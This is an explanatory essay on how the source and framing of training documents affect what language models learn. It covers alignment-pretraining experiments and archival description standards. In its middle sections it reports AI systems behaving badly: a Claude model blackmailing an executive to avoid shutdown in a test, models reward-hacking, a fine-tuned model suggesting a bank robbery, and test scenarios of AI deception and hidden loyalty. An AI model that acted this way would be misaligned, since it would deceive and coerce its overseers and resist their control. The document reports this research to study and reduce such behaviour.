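# Recording where training documents came from and how they were framed

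## What provenance and framing are, and how a language model can miss them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, called the training corpus, most of which comes from the public web. People wrote those documents to inform, sell, amuse, threaten, or preserve what somebody else said, among other purposes. Provenance is the record of who made a document, where it appeared and through whose hands it passed. Framing is how the document presents its content, whether as assertion, quotation, fiction, warning, satire or evidence. Readers pick up both from a cover, a masthead or a web address, but most models in training receive little besides the words.

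Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, give the example of web pages about Tim Cook. Biographies introduce him as the chief executive of Apple, while a meme jokes that "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Readers know from the source which of the two to take literally, but training treats both as the same kind of sample. This matters more when the text is harmful, because a quoted threat, a villain's speech and a sincere instruction to do harm can also look alike once their origins are removed. AI safety researchers have yet to establish whether developers could record origin and framing for trillions of words, and whether a model that had this record would learn differently from quoted harm.

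### Learning by predicting the next token

Before training, software cuts each document into tokens, short strings of characters that are often whole words or parts of words. The model takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that does come next. The penalty for each prediction is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01.

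Pretraining, the first and longest stage, repeats this across the whole corpus. It teaches the model more than spelling and grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model that continues a worked multiplication correctly needs some grasp of the algorithm, and one that continues a story about two rival colleagues needs to represent what each of them wants. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any kind of document. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, reinforcing the replies they prefer. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

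The penalty does not depend on who is speaking. If the model gave the same probability to a word in an encyclopedia and a word in a murderer's monologue, the penalty is the same for both.

### Provenance, framing and metadata

The word provenance comes from archives and museums. One archival definition in InterPARES Trust's *provenance* entry covers an item's origins, custody and ownership. Another, broader definition covers the relationships between records and the people or organisations that created, kept and used them. Even provenance in the broader sense can leave framing unclear. For example, an archivist may know who wrote a letter and who owned it afterwards without knowing whether the writer was joking.

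Metadata is information about a document that is kept beside its text or attached to it, such as an address, a date or a genre. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) defines it for its purposes as information about source, style or human preference that the text itself does not directly show. Metadata may therefore describe provenance, framing or both, or it may describe neither, as with a word count.

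Documents from the same source can easily differ in framing. A publisher's web address can host both a novel about a poisoner and a manual on the safe storage of pesticides, and a record of the address alone would not distinguish them. If an admirer posts a politician's speech in praise and a historian posts the same text in horror, a record of the original speaker would not show that difference.

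In an invented example of these layers, a town museum has a web page about life there in the 1930s. The curator explains in the opening sentence that a local party office printed a leaflet in 1934 and pushed it through letterboxes. The leaflet's text follows, about three hundred words urging townspeople to boycott shops owned by members of a minority. It includes the lines "Do not buy from them. Write down the names of those who do." In the closing paragraph, the curator describes what happened to two of the shopkeepers' families and calls the leaflet an instrument of persecution.

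This page has two sources and two framings. The party office wrote the leaflet to urge readers to act, and the museum shows it as evidence. Labeling the page only "museum" omits who wrote the harmful sentences, while labeling it only "party leaflet, 1934" omits why they are on the page.

### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using words, which is saying something oneself, and mentioning them, which is reporting or quoting them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), "Jim went to Paris" uses a name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to talk about a word. In the same way, the museum mentions the sentence "Do not buy from them", which the party used.

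Beyond such clear cases, philosophers disagree about how to draw the distinction. Quotation marks are not a reliable test, since speech has no obvious equivalent and print often uses italics or indentation instead. Some words are also used and quoted at the same time. If the curator writes that the party wanted to "cleanse" the high street, the curator is using the word in the sentence and also reporting it as the party's.

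The distinction between using words and mentioning them matters in practice when the words are harmful. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied counterspeech, which is replies that oppose hateful or false posts. A reply usually has to repeat a claim to reject it. Across 1,826 pairs of posts and replies, the longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.44 words. Online writers often leave out quotation marks, and the classifiers that the researchers tested frequently mistook mentions for uses. Reporters, teachers, lawyers and people testifying about abuse also repeat harmful words for similar reasons.

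But framing is broader than mention. A novelist who writes a villain's speech is not quoting anyone, but does not assert what the villain says. A satirist may assert the opposite of what the words mean. A record that only marked quotations would miss both cases.

A model can also miss framing because it predicts each token only from the tokens before it. On the museum page, the curator's opening sentence can affect how the model predicts the leaflet, but the condemnation at the end cannot. From the closing paragraph, the model learns instead that condemnation may follow a leaflet like this one. Developers also pack documents into sequences of fixed length, and a sequence can begin in the middle of a document. If one began just after the curator's sentence, it would contain three hundred words of propaganda with no introduction. Gao and colleagues started every sequence with a new document,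 even though this meant discarding some text, because it improved their models' results.

### Guessing the source

A model without a label can still pick up a good deal about the source from the words themselves. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe this with a short formula. In plain notation it reads:

p(next | text) = sum over sources f of p(next | text, f) × p(f | text)

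Here "text" is everything so far, "next" is a possible continuation, and f is a possible source, such as Wikipedia or the discussion site Reddit. The term p(next | text, f) is the probability of the continuation if the text comes from f, and p(f | text) is the probability that f is the source, given the text so far. The model's prediction is an average over the possible sources, weighted by how likely each source is given the text.

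Suppose a document can come from only two sources, a novel or a manual. A certain harmful continuation has probability 0.6 in the novel and 0.01 in the manual, and the text so far makes the novel 20 percent likely. The model then gives the continuation a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.128, nearly all of which comes from the novel. Labeling the source as a manual lowers the probability to 0.01, and labeling it as a novel raises it to 0.6. A correct label therefore makes predictions sharper, but it can also make a harmful continuation more likely.

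Training teaches a model to rely on labels because the right label reduces its penalty. By the same arithmetic, when the harmful continuation appears in a novel, the penalty is 2.06 for a model that sees no label and 0.51 for a model that sees the right one.

It also shows how harmful text can make more harmful text likely. Suppose the harmful continuation appears, whether the model produced it or a user typed it. The probability of "novel" rises from 0.2 to 0.12 / 0.128, or about 0.94. If the same figures hold for the next passage, the chance of more harm is now about 0.56, whereas with the label fixed at "manual" it would still be 0.01. This is what Castillo and colleagues mean when they write that the estimate of the source "belongs to whoever writes the context". A few sentences in the style of Reddit can be enough to make a model continue in that style.

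The museum page is a harder case than the novel and the manual. Halfway through the leaflet, the next word is the same whether the page belongs to the museum, an admirer or the party's own press, because all three reproduce the same text. The probabilities p(next | text, f) barely differ, so a label hardly improves the model's predictions there. It helps where the quotation begins and where it ends and the museum's comment or the admirer's praise follows. Next-token prediction therefore does little to teach a model to connect the framing with the quoted words.

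### Where the formula stops

The formula describes an ideal predictor. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used an earlier, more general version to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. In that version, each document has a hidden "concept" behind it instead of a source. The paper assumed that the model fits its training data exactly. Real models only approximate both terms in the formula, and a label can improve one while harming the other.

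Higuchi and colleagues showed this with small models and artificial languages. One of 32 grammars generated each training sentence. The researchers trained some models with tokens identifying the grammar before about half the sentences, and others without any. They then tested how well the models could complete sentences from the first five symbols, without the tokens. Models trained without metadata produced a grammatical sentence 81 percent of the time, and models trained with the fullest metadata never did. Given 25 symbols, the two groups succeeded 82 and 83 percent of the time. The researchers argue that a model often given the source during training gets worse at inferring it, which hurts performance when the prompt is short. Artificial grammars are far simpler than the web, but the trade-off matters for any plan to label training data, since most users will never supply a label.

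A larger gap is that the formula covers prediction but not behaviour, and a model can predict quoted harm well without endorsing it. Given the first lines of the 1934 leaflet, a good base model should be able to write more in the same vein, as a historian could. Marks and colleagues describe pretrained models as something like authors who can voice many characters, including the Assistant. They compare a child who is praised for bullying and learns to be a bully with a child who is praised for playing a bully in the school play and learns to act. They are unsure how complete this picture is, but it gives "learned as endorsed" a meaning that researchers can test, which is that the behaviour appears when the model acts as an assistant and nobody has asked for it. For example, the assistant has learned the leaflet as endorsed if it recommends boycotting the minority's shops when a user asks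 where to shop in the town, but not if it only recites the leaflet for a history lesson.

Research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example leads to broad bad behaviour, supports distinguishing between the two. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank. The researchers found a pattern of activity in the model, the "toxic persona" feature, that controlled the effect. Strengthening it in the original model caused the misbehaviour, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed it. In pretraining documents, the feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The model could apparently already voice such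 characters, and fine-tuning brought that ability into the assistant's own replies.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether the documents alone would make a model misaligned. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated similar features in four open models, and found many stories of villains and domination. They then fine-tuned three of the models on these human-written texts, each paired with a suitable user prompt. Misaligned answers stayed below 5 percent, and the model with the highest rate, 4.58 percent, was incoherent in about a third of its answers. They also had another model write new questions and assistant-style answers based on the same pages. Fine-tuning on these raised the rate to as much as 10.42 percent, with far less incoherence. The model that reached this rate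 gave 3.96 percent misaligned answers when fine-tuned on answers built the same way from random pages, so both the villainous content and the format contributed.

The result fits the idea that harm in a document becomes the assistant's behaviour only when something ties it to the assistant's role, but does not prove it. The researchers could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of machine-written text made the difference, and they lacked the compute to add or remove such documents during pretraining. Wang and colleagues also saw some broad misalignment after fine-tuning on human-written data, but only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

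### Where the record can sit

Developers who record provenance and framing also have to decide where to put that record. If they keep it in a separate file, such as a catalogue or a crawl log, people can use it to exclude a site, trace a complaint or measure how much of a corpus is fiction. The model never sees this file, so the file can affect what the model learns only when people use it to choose which documents to include.

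Words or tokens in the text do reach the model. Gao and colleagues put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document and used loss masking on it, which means the model saw the line but was not trained to predict it. The curator's opening sentence is the same kind of label, written in ordinary prose. But anyone who can write a prompt can write such a label. When the researchers put the invented address factquizmaster.com before general-knowledge questions, their model answered better. This is useful to honest users, but a dishonest user can make up an address just as easily.

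A separate input keeps the label outside the running text, so the model can use it but the text cannot alter it. Castillo and colleagues built a model along these lines. If the museum's label were supplied this way, it would remain intact after three hundred words of leaflet, even if it were wrong.

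## Stories and warnings about AI in the training data

Unlike the 1934 leaflet about shopkeepers, text about AI bears on how an AI system should act, because developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant. A summary of a film in which a computer lies to its crew describes the kind of character the model will have to play, and so does a safety paper on why a model might lie to its developers. If a model reproduces harm it has read about only when something connects that harm to the assistant's role, documents like these supply part of the connection.

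In March 2025, the researcher Alex Turner set out the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, which holds that a model trained on depictions of misaligned AI becomes more misaligned itself. A misaligned system works against what its developers and users intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. *Alignment Pretraining*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, describes two ways this could happen. A model in training to become an assistant may adopt the persona of a scheming AI because it has already learned that persona well. It may also learn a strategy that it would otherwise have had to invent. Marking a document as fiction might weaken the first effect but would do little about the second, because a strategy described in a novel can work just as well in reality.

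### Models that differ in what they read about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis by training models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a stage called midtraining. One model was trained on unaltered web text, and another on a version with most mentions of AI removed. Two more were trained on the unaltered text plus synthetic documents, written by other language models, that made up about 1 percent of the tokens. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

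The filter removed documents based on a list of terms, regardless of how they were framed. It removed any document that named the fictional computer HAL 9000, the developer Anthropic or the safety organisation MIRI, and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the midtraining data. The removed midtraining documents included a news report on a public hearing about military ethics.

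To measure misalignment, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers two actions, and the misaligned one would usually benefit the AI. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or make it look obedient while secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The tested model gets a prompt with a line such as "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)" and picks an answer. The researchers averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt.

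Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, podcasts and essays. The synthetic documents cover the same situations, with roughly 2,800 documents per question in each direction. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and have no matching synthetic documents, so they are the better test of whether a model has learned something general.

The table shows how often, in percent, the models chose the misaligned action in measurements by Tice and colleagues. The last column gives results for the same models after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

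| Text about AI in training | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Assistant, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 |
| Misaligned documents at the very end | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |
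| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Aligned documents at the very end | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Among the models trained on synthetic documents throughout, documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, cutting misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. The effect carried over to the textbook questions. Removing text about AI helped less. Adding documents about misaligned AI throughout training raised the rate by only six percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions, which is weak support for the hypothesis in its original, pessimistic form.

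When the researchers instead saved the misaligned documents for an extra billion tokens at the end of training, half of them synthetic, the rate rose to 74 percent, and it rose on the textbook questions too. Depictions of bad behaviour can therefore strongly affect a base model, at least when they are concentrated near the end of training rather than spread out as they are in ordinary web text.

A base model that chooses the misaligned action may only be predicting what an AI in such a story would do, not showing how it would act itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a finished assistant, could predict misaligned behaviour without adopting it. It chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when instructed to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. The assistants' rates are therefore better evidence than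 the base models' of what training has taught a model to endorse.

### Six genres and no comparison between them

The synthetic documents were research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries. Both sets mixed all six forms, and Tice and colleagues did not compare the forms or give separate results for any of them. Such a comparison would have been close to a direct test of framing. It remains unknown whether a thriller about a lying machine has the same effect as a safety paper about one.

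The instructions for writing the documents required an account of what the AI did, why it did it and why it would not take the other action, but they did not require a judgment of its behavior. Some of the misaligned documents include one anyway. A textbook chapter about an AI that hides its abilities during a test states that the chapter's goal is "not to endorse deception but to illuminate the safety design challenges". A mock safety paper about a dishonest monitor states that it will present ways to reduce the risk. But in a science fiction passage, the narrator explains at length why a machine called Nysa hides its abilities, with no sign of disapproval. All three went into the same set of documents, so the results cannot show whether the disclaimers made any difference.

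A side experiment with stories alone comes closest to a comparison. The researchers had public-domain fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. They also tried new stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Both sets reduced misaligned choices much less than the main documents did. But the stories were longer and less focused on AI, and few of their situations resembled the test questions. Any of these differences could explain the result, so it is weak evidence that models learn less from stories because they are fiction.

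The formula in the previous section still gives a reason to expect genre to matter. When nothing in a text indicates its genre, the model's prediction averages over the possible sources. If AI systems misbehave more often in fiction than in factual reports, the fiction raises the predicted probability of misbehaviour, and labelling the text as a factual report would lower it.

Safety papers are factual in form, but many describe AI systems misbehaving, so a label reading "research paper" could make a model trained on them more likely to misbehave. A useful label would have to record that the example is hypothetical and that the paper gives it as a warning. A test of such labels would keep the AI's action the same, vary the framing, and give each version an equal number of tokens.

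### What later training leaves

Some critics of the hypothesis think that stories about AI in the training data matter little. After the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems turn against their makers, people told its authors that such stories might cause what they warned about. The authors reply that pretraining is a minority influence on a model's values and that post-training matters much more. As evidence, they cite Claude, which mostly behaves like the helpful character it was trained to be, despite the many stories about murderous robots on the internet. They also expect companies to spend a growing share of computing power on training models to solve hard problems, which they think will give the models other goals, such as a drive to succeed. They admit that they know of no formal argument linking a training stage's share of computing power to its share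 of influence over a model's values.

The clearest evidence for the hypothesis, in their view, is a 2025 experiment by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, which means gaming the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. The researchers trained Claude on invented encyclopedia articles and blog posts. According to one set, Claude constantly reward-hacks and this is a big problem, while according to the other, it never does. The model trained on the first set was then more likely to reward-hack when a difficult task made it tempting.

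This result matters for framing because the model picked up the behaviour even though the documents presented it as a fault. The documents also named Claude, which tied the behaviour to the assistant far more closely than a story about another machine would.

The AI Futures Project answers that fine-tuning on a concentrated set of documents makes them much more prominent than the same text scattered through a pretraining corpus, and that later training removed most of the effect. Some of the effect survived training that only taught the model how to format its answers. It dropped steeply after every kind of training that addressed behaviour, although a slight increase remained in one condition.

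The models of Tice and colleagues provide a tougher test of this objection, because some were trained on the documents during pretraining. Their post-training used about two million example conversations, followed by about 260,000 pairs of better and worse replies. On the article questions, the rates in the table ranged from 1 to 74 percent before post-training and from 13 to 46 percent afterwards, so the earlier training data still made a difference of more than 30 points. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text.

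The post-training was simpler than what leading developers use. It included no reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing toxic or dangerous requests, while the test questions were about deception and power. The researchers think this mismatch is why post-training slightly worsened the models trained on aligned documents.

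OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) filled part of this gap. The company took a pretrained model the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens. It trained a second copy on the same number of misaligned documents and gave a third neither set. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, but left out safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

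The three models came out in the expected order on the original multiple-choice questions, though the differences were smaller. That order did not hold on tests that were less like the documents. The copies trained on documents about aligned and misaligned AI scored about the same on five of seven tests in a chat format. Of the other two, the misaligned-AI copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, and the aligned-AI copy did better on a test that gave the model a motive to blackmail someone. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating.

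OpenAI's result supports the critics, at least for tests that resemble real use. It is not conclusive, because the company tried only one collection of documents, in a modest amount and after pretraining had ended. The result also fits only half of what the AI Futures authors expect. They predicted that training on hard problems would push models towards power-seeking, but as reinforcement learning went on, OpenAI's models became better aligned on every chat test except blackmail.

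Both experiments also produced a result that simple imitation doesn't easily explain. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the assistant trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining had a lower rate of misaligned behaviour than the one trained on only ordinary web text (27 percent against 35 percent). In OpenAI's experiment, the copy trained with misaligned documents did at least as well on every chat test as the copy trained with neither set. OpenAI suggests that training on descriptions of misbehaviour may make it more salient to the model, so that later training can correct it with fewer examples. If so, removing every warning about AI from a corpus could make a model harder to align. However, models given the misaligned documents near the end of training were still worse than average after post-training, which is a reason for caution.

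Training on documents about well-behaved AI did not consistently reduce emergent misalignment in a study by Tice and colleagues. They fine-tuned their assistants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All of the assistants developed emergent misalignment, including the one trained on those documents.

### Comments in the assistant's own voice

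All of these documents describe an AI from the outside. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, instead inserted the assistant's reactions into ordinary web pages. They scored about 500 million documents for harmful content and selected all the harmful ones, plus an equal amount of harmless text, which came to about 10 percent of the documents. They inserted a comment, averaging 53 tokens, at a random point in each selected document. Another model wrote these comments in the first person, following a written set of values called a constitution. A special marker before each comment signalled the change of speaker.

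Each comment responds only to the text before it, as the curator's closing paragraph on the museum page responds to the leaflet. The curator's paragraph teaches a model that condemnation may follow propaganda, whereas the inserted comment teaches it that the speaker after the marker condemns propaganda. Post-training then puts the same marker before the assistant's replies and uses examples that express the same values, so that the assistant takes on this speaker's character.

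The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They added the same comments throughout pretraining for some models and only near the end for others. On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, adding the comments throughout reduced risky choices by 19 percentage points more than adding them late. With smaller models and less text, the advantage was only about 4 points. Adding the comments only near the end was enough to make the models better at resisting attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers.

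In one of their smaller experiments, the researchers replaced the first-person comments with third-person ones or plain summaries, and the models followed the constitution hardly any better than a model without comments. This suggests that a disapproving note beside a harmful passage may do little for an assistant's values unless it is written in a voice the assistant will later use. The evidence comes from models with only 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers scored values by the probabilities the models gave to fixed answers, not by the models' behavior in realistic tasks.

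The method also depends heavily on post-training, since the models improved on moral dilemmas only when the post-training replies matched the comments' style and values. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened the models' values, although models trained on the comments from the start stayed ahead of the others. Mixing in 5 percent safety examples reversed most of the loss. Minder and colleagues do not know whether the effect would survive large-scale reinforcement learning.

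### Stories written for Claude

Besides running experiments, Anthropic uses documents of this kind to train Claude. The background is a test in which Claude Opus 4 played an AI monitoring a fictional company's email. The model discovered that the executive about to shut it down was having an affair and wrote him a threatening message, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). In May 2026, Anthropic attributed this kind of behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, and named science fiction as the most likely source.

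Anthropic first trained Claude on situations resembling the test. According to Anthropic, this lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve results on separate audits, so it made misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably worked better, even though these texts looked nothing like the tests. Anthropic reported that the combination could cut misbehaviour in agent tasks by more than a factor of three. In trials with smaller models, those that were better aligned at the start of reinforcement learning stayed better aligned throughout, which is evidence that later training does not always erase such effects.

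Good examples could reduce bad behaviour whatever its source, so the success of the new stories does not prove that the old ones caused the blackmail. Anthropic's results are more favourable to fiction than those of Tice and colleagues, possibly because Anthropic combined the stories with documents that explain the values behind them, or because its models are far more capable.

In *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, Alexandre Variengien (2026) argues that synthetic documents may work well on moderately capable models but fail on models that understand their own situation. Such a model could recognise that its developer invented a news report about a virtuous AI to influence it. It might then conclude that its makers deceive it, and develop a persona that deeply distrusts them. If lessons from pretraining persist through later training, that distrust could persist too. Variengien calls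 the argument speculative and, in a later comment on the post, agrees that the evidence for it is weak.

The worry is that synthetic research papers, unlike openly fictional stories, misrepresent where they came from. Developers could attach a note explaining that they wrote the document to show how they hope an AI will behave. This would remove the deception but might also weaken the lesson. Neither Tice and colleagues nor OpenAI tried adding such a note.

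## How archives record where a document came from

Archivists attached explanatory notes to documents long before AI developers had reason to. An archive holds the papers that people and organisations accumulate as they live and work, such as letters, minutes and account books. Few of these papers have a title page, and their writers seldom expected strangers to read them. Later readers can make sense of them only if someone has recorded who made them and how they reached the archive.

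### Keeping one creator's records together

Until the nineteenth century, archivists mostly sorted papers by subject, place or date. During the French Revolution, the new national archives in Paris took in royal charters, court records and the papers of abbeys and exiled princes. According to *Theoretical Principles and Practical Problems of Respect des fonds in Archival Science* (Duchein, 1983), the first two directors planned to merge all of this into one collection with five divisions, including one for papers they found historically interesting. Afterwards, archivists often could not tell where a document had come from.

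In April 1841, a circular from the French interior ministry introduced a different rule for local archives. The historian Natalis de Wailly, who devised it, wanted archivists to group all documents that came from the same body, family or individual. He called such a group a fonds, and the rule became known as respect des fonds. Documents that merely mention a family do not belong in its fonds, so a police report on a shopkeeper stays with the police records. CLIR's *The Archival Paradigm*, a history of these principles from an American library organisation, dates the French rule to 1839 rather than 1841. In 1881, the Prussian State Archives added the rule of original order, under which archivists also keep the papers in their creator's order.

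Both rules protect information that is not in the document itself. Duchein gives the example of a map in the archives of an exploring expedition. Its presence there is a fact about the expedition, which a reader would miss if somebody moved the map to a map collection. Similarly, suppose a shopkeeper in the 1930s received a polite letter offering to buy his shop for a third of its value. The letter looks like a low bid if it is filed with business correspondence, but like part of a campaign to drive him out if it is in a file of threats he was collecting for the police.

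*ISAD(G)* (2000), the International Council on Archives' standard and the main international one for describing archives, distinguishes a fonds from a collection, which somebody assembles around a common characteristic without regard to provenance. A training corpus is a collection by this definition, because developers choose pages for their language or quality. They usually also shuffle the pages, which separates each page from the rest of its site.

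The two rules can be difficult to apply. The International Council on Archives' *Records in Contexts Introduction to Archival Description* (2021) says that "original" order can only mean the order at the moment of transfer, since people rearrange their papers while they use them. Some papers arrive in no order at all. New York Public Library's *Original Order* also mentions sellers who rearrange a collection before an archive acquires it.

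It can also be unclear where one fonds ends and another begins. Duchein asks whether a ministry has one fonds or each of its offices has its own. He proposes that a body has its own fonds if it has a legal existence, defined powers, a known place in a hierarchy, a head who can take some decisions alone and, as far as possible, a known internal organisation. The web raises a similar problem. One company runs Reddit, but each forum has its own moderators and rules, and each user has their own purposes. If a label gives only the site's address, all of them appear as one source.

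### The leaflet at four levels

Under ISAD(G), archivists describe a fonds first and then, if they have time, its series, files and finally items, such as a single letter. The standard's four rules for this are to work from the general to the specific, give only the information that suits each level, link each description to the one above it, and avoid repeating information already given at a higher level.

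To apply this to the 1934 leaflet on the museum's web page, suppose that the museum received it with the papers of one of the two shopkeepers' families, the Kellers. The descriptions might look like this:

| Level | Title | Other information at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Fonds | Keller family papers, 1908–1951 | Three boxes. The Kellers ran a draper's shop and belonged to the minority that the party persecuted. A granddaughter gave the papers to the museum in 1988. |
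| Series | Shop records, 1919–1938 | Accounts, orders and letters, in the family's own order. |
| File | Boycott and threats, 1933–1936 | Leaflets, anonymous letters and a draft complaint to the police. Mr Keller collected them as evidence. |
| Item | Leaflet by the local party office urging a boycott, 1934 | One printed sheet, which came through the shop's letterbox. |

ISAD(G) has 26 elements of description but treats only six as essential for exchanging descriptions between countries: the reference code, title, creator, dates, extent and level of description. The creator is the person, family or organisation that created, accumulated or maintained the records, here the Kellers. The party office is the leaflet's author, which is not an essential element. An archivist could therefore fill in all six correctly and name the party only in the title, or not at all. Mr Keller's reason for keeping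 the leaflet is also optional, although it explains the leaflet's presence better than anything else in the table.

The rule against repetition saves work, but it makes each entry depend on the ones above it. The leaflet's own entry doesn't show that the Kellers were among its targets. A reader in the archive can learn this by following the links upwards, but a program that copied only the item and its entry into a training corpus would lose the information. Developers who borrowed the system would therefore have to copy the relevant facts down to every document.

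Another optional element, archival history, covers changes of ownership and anything people did to the papers. One of the standard's examples describes the papers of Eddie Mabo, a Torres Strait Islander who campaigned for indigenous land rights. The National Library of Australia bought them from his widow in 1995. Library staff kept the files that Mabo had labelled, moved some clearly misfiled papers after consulting his family, and arranged the loose papers themselves. The description includes these steps, so readers can tell Mabo's order from the library's.

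ISAD(G) can't describe the museum's web page in the same detail. The standard's smallest unit is the item, and the page would be one item. The leaflet's text makes up most of the page but would have no entry of its own.

### From a tree to a network

The International Council on Archives' *Records in Contexts Conceptual Model* (2023) replaces ISAD(G) and three companion standards. Archivists who use it describe people, groups, activities and records separately, then connect them with named relations. A fonds can still contain series and files, but a record can also have relations to things outside its own branch of the hierarchy. The model allows for descriptions of parts of a record as well, so the leaflet's text inside the web page can have its own author and date. In plain words, the relations for the museum page might include these:

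- The party office wrote the leaflet.
- The Kellers received the leaflet and kept it.
- The curator wrote the web page.
- The leaflet's text is part of the web page.

The model also has stricter rules about which facts pass from a group of records to its members. Some facts concern only the group, such as who assembled it, while others summarise its contents, such as a range of dates. Archivists can pass a fact down only if it is true of every member, such as the activity that all the records document. The Keller papers run from 1908 to 1951, but that range does not give the leaflet's date. The same test would prevent a common mistake in labelling websites. A page can inherit the label "satire" from its site only if every page there is satire. On a site that merely publishes a lot of satire, the inherited label might be wrongly applied to a sincere apology or a notice about subscriptions.

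Records in Contexts deliberately leaves out the technical details of preserving digital files. The International Council on Archives' *Combining RiC with other standards* refers archivists to PREMIS, a metadata standard for digital preservation maintained by the Library of Congress. PREMIS links digital objects to events and to the people, organisations or software responsible for them. If the museum scans the leaflet, extracts the text and later converts the file to a new format, it can record each step as an event with a date and an outcome. It can also record checks for changes to a file, which compare a short code computed from the file's contents with an earlier one. CLIR warns that converting files to new formats puts digital evidence at particular risk, because it can unintentionally alter the data's structure or appearance. Web crawlers keep a much less detailed record in web-archive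 files, which store each download with its address and capture time.

PROV, which the web standards body W3C published in 2013, is more general. It describes any history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An activity uses some entities and generates others, and agents are responsible for the activity. One entity can derive from another, and PROV has special relations for revisions, quotations and primary sources. A publisher could state in machine-readable form that a passage on the museum's page is quoted from the leaflet, even if the page had no quotation marks.

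But the quotation relation would be the same whether the page was an admirer's or the museum's. An archivist would explain the difference in a written description. A developer who wanted a model to learn from that difference would need a separate field for framing.

Richer descriptions also take more work. The International Council on Archives expected hierarchical description to prevail in the near future, partly because archivists understand it well and it is comparatively cheap.

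### Hateful records and disputed descriptions

Archives keep hateful documents because they are evidence. The British archivist Hilary Jenkinson, whom CLIR quotes, wrote in 1944 that archivists should pass documents on without adding or removing anything. Any comment therefore has to go in the description. ISAD(G) helps keep the document's words separate from the archivist's by distinguishing a formal title, which appears on the document, from a title the archivist supplies. If the leaflet had a slur as its heading, the archivist could mention the slur by recording the heading as a formal title, and use neutral words everywhere else.

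Many archives, including the National Archives of the United States, also publish content statements, which warn readers that records or old catalogue entries may contain offensive language and explain why the archive keeps them. Some archives also revise entries in which earlier staff used a slur or repeated a persecutor's account as fact. ISAD(G) has elements for recording who wrote a description, under which rules and when, so a reader can see that an entry is a later revision. A content statement takes little work because one text can cover a whole catalogue, but it does not identify which documents are hateful or who in them is speaking.

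A caption can be more exact. Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, reprint a 1941 *Life* magazine article that purported to teach Americans to tell Japanese people from Chinese people by their features. Their caption gives the magazine and date and explains the article's hostile purpose, and they use the article to warn against datasets that label people by physical traits. Like the museum's page, theirs includes both material from a hostile source and an explanation of why it is there. A training pipeline that extracted the image without the caption would keep the hostile material without that explanation.

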